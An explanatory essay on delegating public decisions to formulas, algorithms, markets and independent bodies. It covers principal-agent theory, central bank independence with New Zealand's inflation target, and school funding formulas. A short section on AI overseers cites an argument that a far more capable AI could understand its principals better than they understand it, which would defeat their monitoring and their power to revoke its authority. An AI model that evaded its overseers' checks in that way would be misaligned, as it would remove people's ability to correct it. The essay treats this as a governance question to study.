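# Delegating public decisions to rules, algorithms, markets and independent bodies, and what the record implies for AI overseers

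## What does it mean to hand a public decision to a procedure?

Delegation means giving another person, body or procedure the authority to decide something, while keeping some power to set its goal, review its decisions or take the authority back. Governments routinely let central banks set interest rates, formulas divide school money among districts, and regulators independent of ministers approve electricity prices. A procedure is a fixed way of reaching a decision that limits or replaces case-by-case human judgement. It can be a formula, an algorithm, a market or an independent body with a mandate, which states the body's goal and the limits on its authority. Scholars have recently begun to ask when an AI system should hold such authority, and these older arrangements are the obvious place to look for evidence.

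### One school budget, decided five ways

Suppose a school has 400 pupils, 100 of them from poor families, and somebody has to settle its budget for next year.

Suppose a government must set the budget of a school with 400 pupils, 100 of them poor. The education minister could read the school's file, hear from the head teacher and the local member of parliament, and choose a sum. Or parliament could enact a formula, say £5,000 for every pupil plus another £1,500 for each poor pupil. The school would then get £2,000,000 + £150,000 = £2.15 million, without anyone reading its file.

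The ministry could also train an algorithm on past budgets and exam results to estimate the sum at which this school's pupils would probably reach a target score. The weights would come from the data, so nobody would pick the £1,500 by hand. Or the ministry could use a market in which traders bet on the school's results under budgets of £2.1 million and £2.4 million, and pay the larger sum if the prices implied a big enough gain. This is a small version of futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that voters choose the goals and betting markets choose the policies. Finally, parliament could appoint an independent board of five people on fixed terms and require them by statute to secure an adequate education for every pupil.

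The minister seems to drop out of the last four versions. But somebody still holds each of these powers in all five:

- Setting the goal: the power to say what the procedure should achieve and which limits it must respect.
- Supplying the inputs: the power to provide or define the information from which the procedure produces its result.
- Overriding a result: the power to set a result aside in a particular case while leaving the procedure in force.
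- Changing the procedure: the power to rewrite, replace or abolish it for all later cases.

| Who decides | Sets the goal | Supplies the inputs | Can override | Can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Minister, within the law | Officials and the school | Minister | Minister or parliament |
| Formula | Parliament, through the weights | Whoever counts the pupils, often the school | Minister, if the statute allows exceptions | Parliament |
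| Algorithm | Whoever picks the target score | Whoever compiles the past data | The official who signs off the sum | The team or contractor that retrains the model |
| Market | Whoever defines the outcome that bets pay out on | Traders | Minister, by refusing to follow the price | Whoever writes the trading rules |
| Board | Parliament, and the board itself where the statute is vague | The board's staff and the schools that give evidence | A court, or parliament by special law | Parliament |

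Some of these cells are worrying. Under the formula, each school counts its own poor pupils and receives £1,500 for each one, which gives it an incentive to overcount. Parliament must vote to change the formula, but a contractor may be able to change the algorithm in an afternoon.

The person who formally holds the power to decide may also not be the one who holds it in practice. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, the political scientist Giandomenico Majone (1998) describes one minister who used a formal power to override a regulator and another who allegedly applied pressure in private. In Germany, the economics minister openly overruled the Federal Cartel Office, which had rejected a merger between Daimler-Benz and the firm MBB. In Britain, the first head of the National Rivers Authority, the water pollution regulator, resigned, allegedly because a minister had pressed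 for lenient treatment of a textile firm near the minister's constituency. If the allegation is right, the British minister sought the same power over a regulator's decision as the German minister, without having to use it publicly.

### Principals and agents

Political scientists use "principal" for the party that delegates a decision and "agent" for the party that decides on its behalf. The terms come from the economics of organisations, and American scholars applied them in the 1980s to Congress and its regulatory agencies. Mark Thatcher and Alec Stone Sweet (2002) applied them to Western Europe in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*. Their "non-majoritarian institution" is a governmental body that has its own specialised public authority and is neither elected by voters nor directly managed by elected officials. Constitutional courts, central banks, utility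 regulators and the European Commission all qualify, but an ordinary department under a minister does not. Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni (2022) add in *Reversing delegation?* that elected politicians can override such bodies only under strict conditions, if at all.

An agent usually knows more than its principal about the matter in hand, and it develops interests of its own, including a sincere interest in what it thinks is good policy. The gap between what the principal would have preferred and what the agent produces is the "agency loss". A principal can shrink it by granting narrow powers at the start, or by monitoring and reversing decisions later. Both cost something, and an agent on a very short lead is hardly worth having. Thatcher and Stone Sweet write the room that remains as a subtraction:

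zone of discretion = powers delegated − controls the principal can still use

Nobody can quantify this, but it explains why two boards with identical powers may be very different if the minister can veto one board's budget and has no control over the other.

Majone calls an agent at the far end of the scale a trustee. Its principals have handed it authority more or less completely and permanently, often including authority over themselves. The European Court of Justice is a trustee when it interprets the EU treaties, because its rulings bind the member states that signed them. It is closer to an ordinary agent when it interprets a regulation, because EU legislators can respond by amending the regulation. In terms of the four powers, the principal can no longer override the trustee's results or change the procedure by ordinary means. Thatcher and Stone Sweet concede that nobody has worked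 out where on the scale an agent becomes a trustee.

A formula has no interests and cannot shirk, so any agency loss must come from the people around it. This is why the inputs need to be listed separately. The controls that Majone lists for principals are to create the agency, define its objectives and procedures, appoint its key people, control its budget and monitor what it does. These all act on the agent, so they don't reach the people who supply the inputs, such as the head teacher who fills in the pupil census.

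### Why governments delegate

One reason to delegate a decision is to make a promise believable. A parliament cannot bind the next one, so its promises about the distant future are hard to believe. Majone takes this to be the main reason for delegation today, and his best example is the privatised utility. A water company that has laid its pipes cannot take them elsewhere. Politicians, whose voters all pay water bills, will then be tempted to hold prices below the long-run cost of supply. Investors can foresee this, so they don't invest. Letting a regulator outside the election cycle set prices is meant to reassure them. Nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and some economic historians argue that they did so to stop cities from imposing rules that would scare off investment.

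The older explanation for delegation is that legislators lack expertise. Majone doubts that this is enough by itself, since legislators write very detailed tax law when they want to, and parliamentary committees can hire consultants. Delegation also saves legislators time and quarrels, because they find it harder to agree once a bill specifies who bears the burden.

Rules also treat like cases alike. Under the formula, two schools with identical intakes get the same money, whoever their head teachers know. In the Triple Canopy interview *The Greatest Number*, Theodore Porter, a historian of science, said that personal discretion works especially badly for people seen as different, even when nobody means them harm. He added that professional discretion can still temper a rule.

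Delegation also shifts blame. Ministers who cut a school's budget take less of the blame if they can point to a formula. But Majone, drawing on the political scientist Morris Fiorina, argues that legislators who delegate broadly also give up certainty about what the regulator will do, so cautious legislators should sometimes prefer to delegate narrowly.

These reasons may not explain why governments have actually delegated. Majone objects that governments have always faced blame and the burden of making decisions, so neither can explain why European states delegated little for decades and then a great deal. Thatcher and Stone Sweet raise the same objection to his preferred explanation, commitment problems, which are also old and which governments rarely addressed with independent bodies before the 1980s. Western European states made their central banks independent in the 1990s, when inflation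 was already very low. The contributors to Thatcher and Stone Sweet's volume give more weight to imitation, to professional networks that spread a fashionable model, and to legal obligation, since the Maastricht Treaty required an independent central bank of any country that wanted to join the single currency. Majone answers that privatisation and economic interdependence had made unreliable promises more damaging. That seems right for utilities, but it doesn't fit the timing of central bank independence well, and imitation probably explains much of that change.

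A government that delegates to make a promise believable defeats the purpose if it keeps a strong power to reverse the agent's decisions, whereas one that only wants expertise can keep that power with little downside. Thatcher and Stone Sweet therefore expect weaker controls after the fact where commitment is the aim. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of EU legislation that gave powers to the European Commission and found that statutory constraints were generally associated more with delegation for credibility than with delegation for efficiency. This does not refute the prediction, because a limit in a statute need not be a power to reverse decisions afterwards, but it does suggest that legislators who delegate to bind themselves also tend to constrain the agent.

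### Numbers as an answer to distrust

Porter (1996) argues in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, as he did in his book *Trust in Numbers* (1995), that officials with the authority to use their own judgement give it up for numerical rules when other people distrust that judgement. A profession in a weak position has to show its calculations because it can't simply ask for trust, as a secure profession can.

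His central case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. The Corps had long worked within a patronage system, under congressional committees whose members wanted projects for their own districts and did not look hard at the figures. A 1936 act then required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise it. The act changed little at first, and the Corps's opponents had more effect. Electricity companies that resented public dams, and railways that resented canals, sent representatives to the hearings to challenge in detail the Corps's estimates of freight, power demand and interest rates. They won few of these fights, but they made it very hard for the Corps to keep defending its discretion.

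The Corps had worse trouble with a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive said that the choice between them should depend on the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits, but the agencies counted benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade. Afterwards the government moved towards uniform methods and brought in economists to apply them. The episode clearly shows that control over the inputs is a separate source of power, since the agencies could still fight over the measurements after the President had fixed the test.

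American accountants lost a similar argument in the 1920s and 1930s, when their leaders insisted that figures alone often mislead and that the public should rely on professional judgement. Regulators wanted standard categories, and the profession set up its own standards board to keep a government agency from dictating everything. Porter describes the authority of people who calculate under such rules as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". The presumption that they have no discretion is partly false, because accountants still make judgements within what looks like routine computation, where outsiders have more trouble seeing them.

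Porter's evidence concerns why officials took up the numbers. It gives no particular reason to think that the dams got better.

### Accountability, drift and capture

Majone points out that elected principals can transfer their powers to an agent but not their legitimacy, a drawback of delegation that the economic models leave out. He proposes keeping the agent independent and making it more accountable, which requires a usable definition of accountability.

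Accountability, following Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), is a duty to inform a forum about one's conduct and justify it, where the forum can impose consequences. Bovens divides this process into stages. For example, a school board sends a parliamentary committee its budgets and reasons, the committee questions the board's chair, and then it passes judgement. Consequences may follow, from public censure to a blocked decision. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and he allows for someone other than the forum to impose them. An ombudsman often cannot punish anyone, but can expose waste so that parliament can press the minister.

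The definition excludes much of what is called accountability. Publishing the formula on a website is transparency, because no forum has to read it. Consulting parents before the decision is participation, because accountability concerns what someone has already done. The forum need not be the principal. Courts, for example, hold to account many officials they did not appoint. A formula, an algorithm or a market cannot appear before a committee, so the duty has to fall on the people who hold the four powers. Where several people hold them, each can say that another is responsible.

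Drift is a growing gap between what a procedure does and what it was set up to do, without an open decision to change it. The standard example is the US federal minimum wage, which is not indexed to prices. The rate of $7.25, in force since 2009, had lost 27.4% of its value to inflation by 2022, according to figures in *Litigating Policy Drift*. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) use "drift" only for cases like this one, where the rules stay the same while circumstances change. They use "conversion" for cases where officials reinterpret the rules to serve a new purpose. For anyone asking whether a procedure still does its job, both count as drift in the wider sense. Galvin and Hacker also warn against treating drift as mere neglect, because those who gain from it often block updates on purpose, which attracts less attention than repeal.

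A public procedure is captured when people with a stake in its results steer it towards their own interest and away from the public's. A chain of schools would capture the funding board if it got its own people appointed and they then kept raising the payment for the kind of pupil the chain enrols. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, whose definition is quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, count a regulator as captured only if the diversion is consistent or repeated and the industry intends it and acts to bring it about, so one favourable ruling is not enough to show capture. The definition is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket reading it from the statutes that the legislature has passed. Capture is then easier to establish where the legislature has stated its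 goal clearly, but very hard where the mandate is vague.

### AI overseers and AI advisers

An AI overseer is an AI system with delegated authority to check, approve, score or sanction the conduct of people, organisations or other AI systems. An AI adviser gives an opinion that has no effect until a person with authority adopts it. For example, a system that audits the pupil counts schools report is an overseer if it can stop payments to a suspect school over the weekend, when no staff are working, but an adviser if it can only recommend stopping them and an official must decide on Monday.

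Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, gives an example of an AI acting as an adviser. AI developers have to choose thresholds at which they run a full evaluation of a system's risks. Caputo suggests that an AI could do the research and propose a threshold, while an accountable human might still have to accept or reject it.

The line between advising and deciding can blur, and it did so before people could consult AI. In remarks recorded by the European Commission, Majone complained that scientific advisers made discretionary choices that largely determined the later stages of risk analysis, and that the Commission lacked the expertise to judge those choices. If something went wrong, it was unclear who would take responsibility. He preferred an agency whose head answered for the whole process.

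*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) extends this worry to a superintelligence in a governing role. Rost argues that delegation works today because the principal can monitor the agent, assess its performance and revoke its authority, but that a vastly more capable AI would understand the principal far better than the principal understood it. No actual case supports this argument yet. Majone's complaint does not depend on superintelligence, because an official who may reject a recommendation but cannot tell a bad one from a good one has only a formal power to override it.

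## Did giving interest rates to independent central banks work?

Central banks steer a country's short-term interest rates. A higher rate discourages borrowing and spending, which slows price rises a year or two later and usually puts some people out of work. In many countries finance ministers used to set the rate or pressured the officials who did. Since the late 1980s most governments have passed laws to keep ministers out of the decision. The main argument for these laws was that they would make people believe a promise to keep inflation low. Economists have a formal model of why that should work and fifty years of data on what happened.

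### Why a promise of low inflation is hard to believe

In *Central bank independence* (2026), Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's Bundesbank, traces the theory to a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. They showed that the best plan today may no longer be the best once people have acted on it. Robert Barro and David Gordon applied this idea to inflation in 1983.

Suppose workers and firms agree on next year's wages according to the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labour turns out cheap, firms hire more people and output goes up. The policymaker likes the extra output and dislikes inflation. Writing π for actual inflation and πᵉ for the inflation people expected, the policymaker's score for the year is:

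score = b(π − πᵉ) − (a/2)π²

If b = 2 and a = 0.5, each percentage point of surprise inflation brings a benefit of 2, and inflation of 4% causes a loss of 0.25 × 16 = 4.

The policymaker acts after wages have been agreed, so expected inflation, πᵉ, is already fixed. A little more inflation adds to the score at the rate b and subtracts from it at the rate aπ, so the policymaker raises inflation until aπ = b. Inflation ends up at b/a = 4%, whatever people expected.

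| | Policymaker delivers 0% | Policymaker delivers 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Public expects 0% | 0 | +4 |
| Public expects 4% | −8 | −4 |

Delivering 4% inflation gives the policymaker the better score in both rows. The public can work this out, so it expects 4%, wages rise to match, and output gains nothing. The country scores −4, but it would have scored 0 if people had believed a promise of zero inflation and the policymaker had kept it. People don't believe the promise because, if they did, the policymaker could score +4 by breaking it.

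The −8 is the loss from keeping inflation low when people expect it to be high. New Zealand's governments faced that loss repeatedly in the 1970s and early 1980s. McDermott and Williams, two officials of the country's central bank, write in *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand* that the governments tightened policy several times and loosened it again because they were unwilling to accept the losses in output and jobs.

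Barro and Gordon thought that rules or a reputation for toughness might solve the problem. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. A banker with a = 2 would choose inflation of 1%. Judged by society's own a of 0.5, that outcome would score −0.25 instead of −4. A principal normally worries about an agent whose preferences differ from its own, but here society hires the banker because of that difference.

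The drawback is that Rogoff's banker gives less relief when a shock causes a slump. Suppose b is 3 in a slump, when extra output is worth more, and 1 in a boom. Slumps and booms are equally likely, and the policymaker learns which it is after wages are agreed. A minister with a = 0.5 then delivers 6% inflation in a slump and 2% in a boom. People expect the average, 4%, so a slump brings two points of surprise inflation, which gives some relief. Rogoff's banker delivers 1.5% and 0.5%, so people expect 1% and a slump brings only half a point of surprise.

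Carl Walsh suggested in 1995 that the government could leave the banker's preferences alone and write a contract that penalises inflation. With a penalty of 2 for each point of inflation, the banker chooses the rate at which aπ = b − 2. Inflation is then 2% in a slump and −2% in a boom, so people expect zero inflation and the relief stays at two points.

| Who decides | Slump | Boom | Average inflation | Surprise in a slump | Society's average score |
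|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister, a = 0.5 | 6% | 2% | 4% | 2 points | −3 |
| Rogoff's banker, a = 2 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5 points | 0.19 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation | 0% | 0% | 0% | none | 0 |
| Walsh's contract, a = 0.5 | 2% | −2% | 0% | 2 points | 1 |

With these numbers, the best banker of Rogoff's type has a = 2.5 and scores 0.2, so society should appoint someone stricter on inflation than itself, but not a fanatic. Walsh's contract does better in theory, but it relies on the government to enforce the penalty, and the government was the one tempted by surprise inflation in the first place.

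### New Zealand writes the promise into law

New Zealand was the first country to adopt a formal inflation target. Its prices rose by 10 to 20% a year in the 1970s and 1980s, against averages of 9.1% in Australia and 6.4% in the United States, according to Haworth, Kostanyan and Laxton (2019), in *Transparent Monetary Policy*. On 1 April 1988 the finance minister, Roger Douglas, remarked in a television interview that he was thinking of inflation "around 0, or 0 to one per cent". It had just fallen to 9%, and he feared that people would expect the government to settle for 5 to 7%. Don Brash, who ran the Reserve Bank of New Zealand from 1988 to 2002, tells the story in *Inflation targeting 14 years on* (2002). (Haworth and colleagues give a starting point of 19% in 1988, which is hard to square with Brash's figure and makes the later fall look steeper.)

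New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 gave the Reserve Bank the freedom to set interest rates (instrument independence) but not full freedom to choose its goal (goal independence). Parliament replaced an old list of aims, which had included production, trade and full employment, with stable prices alone. The minister and the governor then set a numerical target, at first 0 to 2% inflation, in a published Policy Targets Agreement. Britain has a similar division, since the finance ministry sets the Bank of England's target. The European Central Bank has more freedom over its goal, because the EU treaties require price stability but the bank itself chose the figure of 2%.

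The minister could still impose a new target without the governor's consent, as long as he published it. Brash thought the publicity made this power safe, because if a minister told the bank to forget inflation and pursue growth, long-term interest rates would jump and the currency would fall. Private pressure, of the kind a British minister allegedly put on the National Rivers Authority, triggers no such market reaction.

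The governor alone set interest rates, and he could lose his job for "inadequate performance" against the target. Brash asked the minister in charge of the bill why the agreement named the governor and not the bank. The minister answered that nobody could fire the whole bank, "But we sure as hell can fire you!" This resembles Walsh's contract, except that the penalty is dismissal, which does not grow with each point of inflation.

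Inflation was below 2% by 1991, ahead of the deadline. Bringing it down hurt the economy. Short-term interest rates reached 15% in 1990, unemployment rose above 10%, and output stagnated from 1989 to 1994, though Haworth and colleagues note that New Zealand was carrying out many other reforms at the time.

The model implies that if people had believed the target, reducing inflation would have led to smaller losses of output and jobs. The economist Guy Debelle compared the sacrifice ratio, the loss of output or jobs for each point of disinflation, in New Zealand and in Australia, which had no target during its own disinflation. The two ratios were similar. Brash replies that New Zealanders' expectations of inflation were more entrenched, and that a new sales tax had raised prices by an estimated 8% just as the bank was trying to reduce inflation. He also recalls that the head of the Council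 of Trade Unions campaigned for moderate wage claims, arguing that with such a target higher wages would mean higher unemployment. The theory depends on this mechanism, but Brash admits he can't prove how much it mattered.

He has better evidence that politicians changed their behaviour. In mid-1990 the government announced an expansionary budget a few months before an election. Long-term interest rates rose, the currency fell and the bank tightened policy. The main opposition party then promised to lower rates through tighter budgets and labour market reform instead of by pressuring the bank.

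### Did missing the target ever cost a governor the job?

Underlying inflation reached 2.2% in the year to June 1995, above the 2% ceiling, and peaked at 2.4% in the year to December 1996. This measure excluded the effects of tax changes, oil shocks and the like. The bank calculated it, so the governor's own staff produced the figure used to judge him. McDermott and Williams concede that this exposed the bank to accusations of manipulating the result, although few people made them. Later agreements returned to the ordinary consumer price index and allowed the governor to explain why inflation had missed the target.

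Parliament debated the breach, according to Scoop's *Is the Reserve Bank the cure or the disease?* In a speech published by the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, Brash argued that some breaches are inevitable because forecasts are uncertain and policy works with a lag, and that what matters is that the bank keeps aiming at the range. After the 1996 election, a new coalition widened the target to 0 to 3%. Brash kept his job after the breach and stayed in office until 2002, according to a biographical note from Princeton University.

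A much larger miss had the same result. Inflation passed 7% in 2022 under Governor Adrian Orr, and the government reappointed him. Nicola Willis, who later became finance minister, criticised the reappointment and has stood by that criticism, according to Croaking Cassandra's *Reading Reserve Bank plans and budgets*. Orr resigned in 2025 amid a dispute over the bank's funding. It seems that no New Zealand governor has ever lost the job for missing the target. *Thinking about the MPC*, from the same blog, argues that decision-makers are most likely to face consequences for poor results when their terms come up for renewal.

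Firing Brash for missing the inflation target by 0.4 of a point would have been absurd, and a governor who feared it might have destabilised the economy to avoid it. The bank made its worst error of the decade in 1997, when it began to guide policy with an index that combined the interest rate and the exchange rate with fixed weights. When the Asian financial crisis hit exports, the currency fell, as it should have, but under the index a weaker currency called for higher interest rates. Brash accepts that this probably deepened the recession of 1997–98. The bank dropped the index in 1999. Because the dismissal clause was tied to inflation, it gave the minister little power to hold the governor to account for that mistake.

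The inflation target itself changed several times. McDermott and Williams counted 13 signed agreements between the minister and the governor. The 1996 agreement raised the top of the range to 3%, and the 2002 agreement raised the bottom to 1%, after which long-run inflation expectations rose immediately. The minister and the governor made these changes openly, so they don't count as drift, but a target that ministers often renegotiate is a weaker promise than the model assumes.

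In 2018 the agreement added support for "maximum sustainable employment", without a numerical target, and a later government removed that goal at the end of 2023. In 2019 a committee took over decisions from the single governor. The Swedish economist Lars Svensson had recommended a committee in 2001. The government refused at the time, and the main argument for a sole decision-maker was that everyone would know whom to blame.

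### What the data show

In the best-known early study, published in 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers scored the legal independence of central banks in sixteen rich countries. They found that higher scores went with lower and steadier inflation, without slower growth. A year earlier, Alex Cukierman and two colleagues had also studied poorer countries. There, legal scores did not predict inflation, but inflation was higher where governors were replaced more often. Nagel concludes that a law granting independence works only if the government respects it.

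A comparison of sixteen countries at one point in time is weak evidence about causes, so later researchers followed countries through their reforms. In *Long run inflation*, Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) used an index of central banks' legal independence in 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. Over that period, 348 reforms raised independence and 95 lowered it. They estimate that moving from the bottom quarter of the index to the top eventually lowers annual inflation by 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and by 10.3 in developing ones.

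*Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, a study by Jung, Romelli and Farvaque for the European Central Bank, used the same index. It measures how reforms affect the growth of the money supply beyond the growth of the economy, and how far inflation strays from its target, but it does not directly measure their effect on inflation. A larger than average reform cut excess money growth by about 2 to 3% after ten years, and the effect was still there after twenty.

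Governments choose when to reform, so Jung and colleagues also looked for reforms prompted by outside pressure. They used the independence of neighbouring central banks to predict a country's own reforms, assuming that the neighbours' laws do not otherwise affect its inflation. That assumption is open to doubt, because governments across a region may turn against inflation at the same time. The estimated effect comes mainly from reforms before 2001. It is absent in autocracies, and weak or absent in countries that already have an inflation target.

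Other studies disagree about where independence works. Nagel cites one that found a significant effect in only a minority of more than 100 countries, and two others that reached opposite conclusions about whether rich or poor countries benefit. He still concludes that independence lowers inflation, but by less than the early correlations suggested. He has an interest in the answer, and much of this research comes from people who work at central banks.

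### Pressure and appointments

A president can put pressure on a central bank without changing the law that governs it. Thomas Drechsel collected records of contacts between US presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Not every contact involves pressure, so he used Richard Nixon's well-documented pressure on Arthur Burns, the Fed's chair, to identify the contacts that did. Athanasopoulos and colleagues quote his finding that such contact can "strongly and persistently raise inflation". The finding relies heavily on the single case of Nixon and Burns.

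Nagel describes a study by two Bundesbank economists of how markets reacted to Donald Trump's attacks on the Fed since 2025. Government bond yields fell, as they would if investors expected lower interest rates. But shares and the dollar also fell, gold rose, and expected inflation was flat or slightly lower. Investors seem to have worried more about American institutions than about prices. The Fed's legal protection was also under strain by then. Schnabel (2026) reports in *The quiet erosion of central bank independence* that the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, used his last press conference to warn of "legal attacks", and the US Supreme Court ruled that year on the president's power to remove officials of independent agencies.

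*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on appointments. It covers 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. The three researchers set aside the routine cases, then all read the news coverage of each remaining change and judged whether politics lay behind the exit or the appointment. They classed 50 of the 132 changes (38%) as political: 45 of 93 in emerging markets and 5 of 39 in advanced economies.

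In countries with no political changes, people expected long-run inflation to be close to target. Expected inflation was about 1 percentage point above target where most changes were political, and more than 2 points above where political changes were the norm. Legal independence scores showed no such pattern.

Bolhuis and colleagues also measured how firmly inflation expectations were anchored. When inflation came in one point above forecast, expected inflation three years ahead rose by 0.16 points under political appointees and by 0.06 under other governors. Forecasters also expected political appointees to react less to inflation. When expected inflation rose by one point, they expected interest rates to rise by about 0.5 points under political appointees and about 0.73 under other governors.

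After the announcement of a political change, interest rates fell while inflation and growth both rose. This fits reasonably well with the Barro-Gordon model, in which surprise inflation raises output until people adjust. The only political appointees who measurably damaged long-term expectations were governors whom the authors class as "unorthodox", for instance because they were willing to help finance the government.

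That last result is questionable because the orthodoxy ratings came from press coverage of each governor's whole term, so a governor who let inflation rise may have been rated unorthodox for that reason. "Political" is also a broad category. It includes the ally whom Argentina's president-elect Javier Milei picked in 2023 to lift currency controls and possibly bring in the dollar, who is hardly the loose-money politician described in the model.

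Jung and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between the turnover of governors and either of the outcomes they studied. But turnover includes retirements and scandals as well as purges, and an earlier study cited by Bolhuis and colleagues found that only early removals and replacement by government allies raised inflation. The findings on law and on appointments are probably compatible, because legal reform seems to have helped most before 2001, when many governments could still easily control the money supply. Once most countries had good laws, the remaining differences were in who was appointed governor.

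Governments may even have offset the laws by changing whom they appoint. Vasso Ioannidou and her co-authors found that appointments became more political as legal independence grew. IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt, cites a count of 35 increases in legal independence since 2016 and 7 decreases. If both trends are real, central banks have become less independent in practice even as the laws protecting them have strengthened. No parliament voted for this drift, and an index of laws can't detect it.

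### Would inflation have fallen anyway?

Romelli (2021) found that reforms tend to follow periods of high inflation. Very high inflation usually falls eventually, so a law passed at the peak will look effective even if it does nothing. High inflation may also lead governments to sack central bank governors, rather than the sackings causing the inflation. The newer studies control for past inflation or money growth, which deals with part of this problem.

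Adam Posen objected in 1995 that a country's dislike of inflation may produce both low inflation and an independent central bank. He argued that the financial sector opposes inflation and has the influence to protect the bank. Germany is the obvious example. The French politician Jacques Delors said, "Not all Germans believe in God, but they all believe in the Bundesbank." A stable national culture cannot easily explain why inflation fell after a reform, but a change in the national mood could explain both. Brash himself points out that many other countries also reached low inflation in the 1990s, and he is not dogmatic about how much the target contributed.

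In 2021–23, inflation passed 9% in the United States and 10% in Britain and the euro area, all of which have independent central banks. Independence does not prevent inflation when energy and supply shocks arrive and central banks react late. The model does not imply otherwise, since it concerns the inflation that people come to expect in ordinary years. Bolhuis and colleagues found that over the whole period to 2024, those expectations were close to target where governments had left appointments alone. New Zealand had a milder episode in 2008, when oil prices pushed inflation to 5.1%. Its central bank cut interest rates by 5.75 points to fight the recession, and long-term expectations stayed within the target range.

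Türkiye shows what can happen when a central bank isn't independent. Its president dismissed three governors in under two years, and inflation went above 80% in 2022. Sylvester Eijffinger and Jakob de Haan, quoted in Unassuming Economist's *Central bank independence*, list it with Argentina, Venezuela and Zimbabwe as countries where politics severely compromised the central bank. These four cases give some idea of what independence protects against, though they don't measure its average benefit.

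### Who gains, and who can object

Since the 2008 financial crisis, central banks have also created money to buy government bonds on a huge scale. This lowers long-term interest rates and raises the prices of bonds, shares and houses, which benefits people who own them, while savers with money in the bank earn less. Crédit Agricole's *Central banks must be neither under control nor out of control* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Kevin Warsh, then in line to chair the Fed, call this a problem of legitimacy. Crédit Agricole's economists add that central banks have also taken on responsibility for financial stability without becoming more accountable. The economist John Cochrane argues in *Central Bank Independence* (2025) that the Fed now needs tighter limits on its mandate and tools, and that more independence alone would not solve its problems.

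Ordinary interest rate decisions create losers as well. New Zealand's currency rose by more than 30% against the US dollar between 1993 and 1997, partly because of tight policy, and its farmers suffered most. Bond buying differs in degree, because it can lift asset prices for a decade, while interest rates move up and down over the years. The bank may also choose which assets to buy.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, offers a test for such cases in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). He would let a legislature hand a power to an independent agency only if:

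- the legislature can state a goal clearly enough for outsiders to check whether the agency meets it;
- society's preferences about that goal are reasonably settled;
- politicians would find it hard to keep their promise if they held the power themselves;
- the agency's tools can be expected to work;
- the agency will not have to make big choices about values or about who gets what.

He also wants the law to set out the agency's powers and procedures, the agency to publish the principles by which it uses its discretion, and everyone to know in advance who decides in an emergency. Setting interest rates to meet a published inflation target meets these conditions well. New Zealand's employment goal, which had no number, does badly on the first condition, and large bond purchases are hard to reconcile with the last. Tucker's conditions are a view about democracy, so inflation data can't confirm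 them, but they explain why a central bank with a good record on prices may still be the wrong body to decide which companies' bonds to buy.

Tucker's conditions do not cover what should happen when the agency fails. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, complain that people often equate accountability with transparency, and argue that somebody must also be able to sanction a central bank that misses the goals in its mandate. Bovens's definition of accountability also requires that an institution can face consequences. Most central banks now publish forecasts and explain their decisions at length, but that alone would not meet either standard.

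The power to sanction a governor for failure can also be used to remove one who is doing the job. In Bolhuis and colleagues' data, governors who left in political changes had served an average of 3.4 years, compared with 6.1 for the rest. New Zealand tried to separate these uses by having the Reserve Bank's board judge the governor against the published agreement and recommend dismissal if he fell short. The minister could appoint only a governor whom the board had recommended, but the minister also appointed the board.

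## What happens when a formula divides public money?

Once a government has adopted a formula, officials look up the figures, do the arithmetic and distribute the money, with no governor for a minister to appoint or dismiss. The British Treasury works out the yearly changes in Scotland's, Wales's and Northern Ireland's budgets this way, and the US Department of Education divides more than $15 billion a year among school districts. People still exercise judgement, mostly when they choose the terms of the formula, but often also when they dislike the result.

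### The parts of a formula

A typical funding formula has four parts: a count of people, extra weight for people in need, an adjustment for local prices, and a floor that stops any recipient's funding from falling. A formula that pays £5,000 per pupil, plus £1,500 for each poor pupil, gives £2.15 million to a school with 400 pupils, 100 of them poor. If staff cost 4% more in the school's region, a price adjustment raises that to £2.236 million. If the school has 360 pupils the next year, 90 of them poor, the formula gives it £2.012 million before the floor is applied. A floor that guarantees the previous year's grant adds about £224,000, so the school keeps the money for pupils who have left.

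American politicians have argued about each part of the formula for Title I, the federal programme that has paid since 1965 for extra teaching in districts with many poor children. Congress first had to decide whom to count. It used the 1960 census and added children in some families on welfare, then a year later added neglected, delinquent and foster children. In the 1970s the welfare count seemed to favour cities, so for a few years Congress included only two-thirds of those children. It then decided that this was unfair to cities and went back to a full count, according to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the ESEA Title I-A Formulas* (2017).

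Setting the weights for need requires an estimate of how much more a poor or sick person costs to serve, which statisticians often base on past spending. The Holtham Commission, which the Welsh Government set up to examine its funding, did this in 2010 with data on 159 local areas in England, Scotland and Wales. It related each area's funding to the number of children and pensioners, the share of families on benefits, long-term illness and a few other characteristics, and concluded that Wales needed 14 to 17% more per person than England. But governments had mostly used their own formulas to divide money among those areas, so the commission's weights partly reproduced earlier officials' judgments about need. Brogaard and Phillips (2026) point out in *Recent changes and the future outlook for Welsh Government funding* that the commission also left out the cost of providing services in Welsh.

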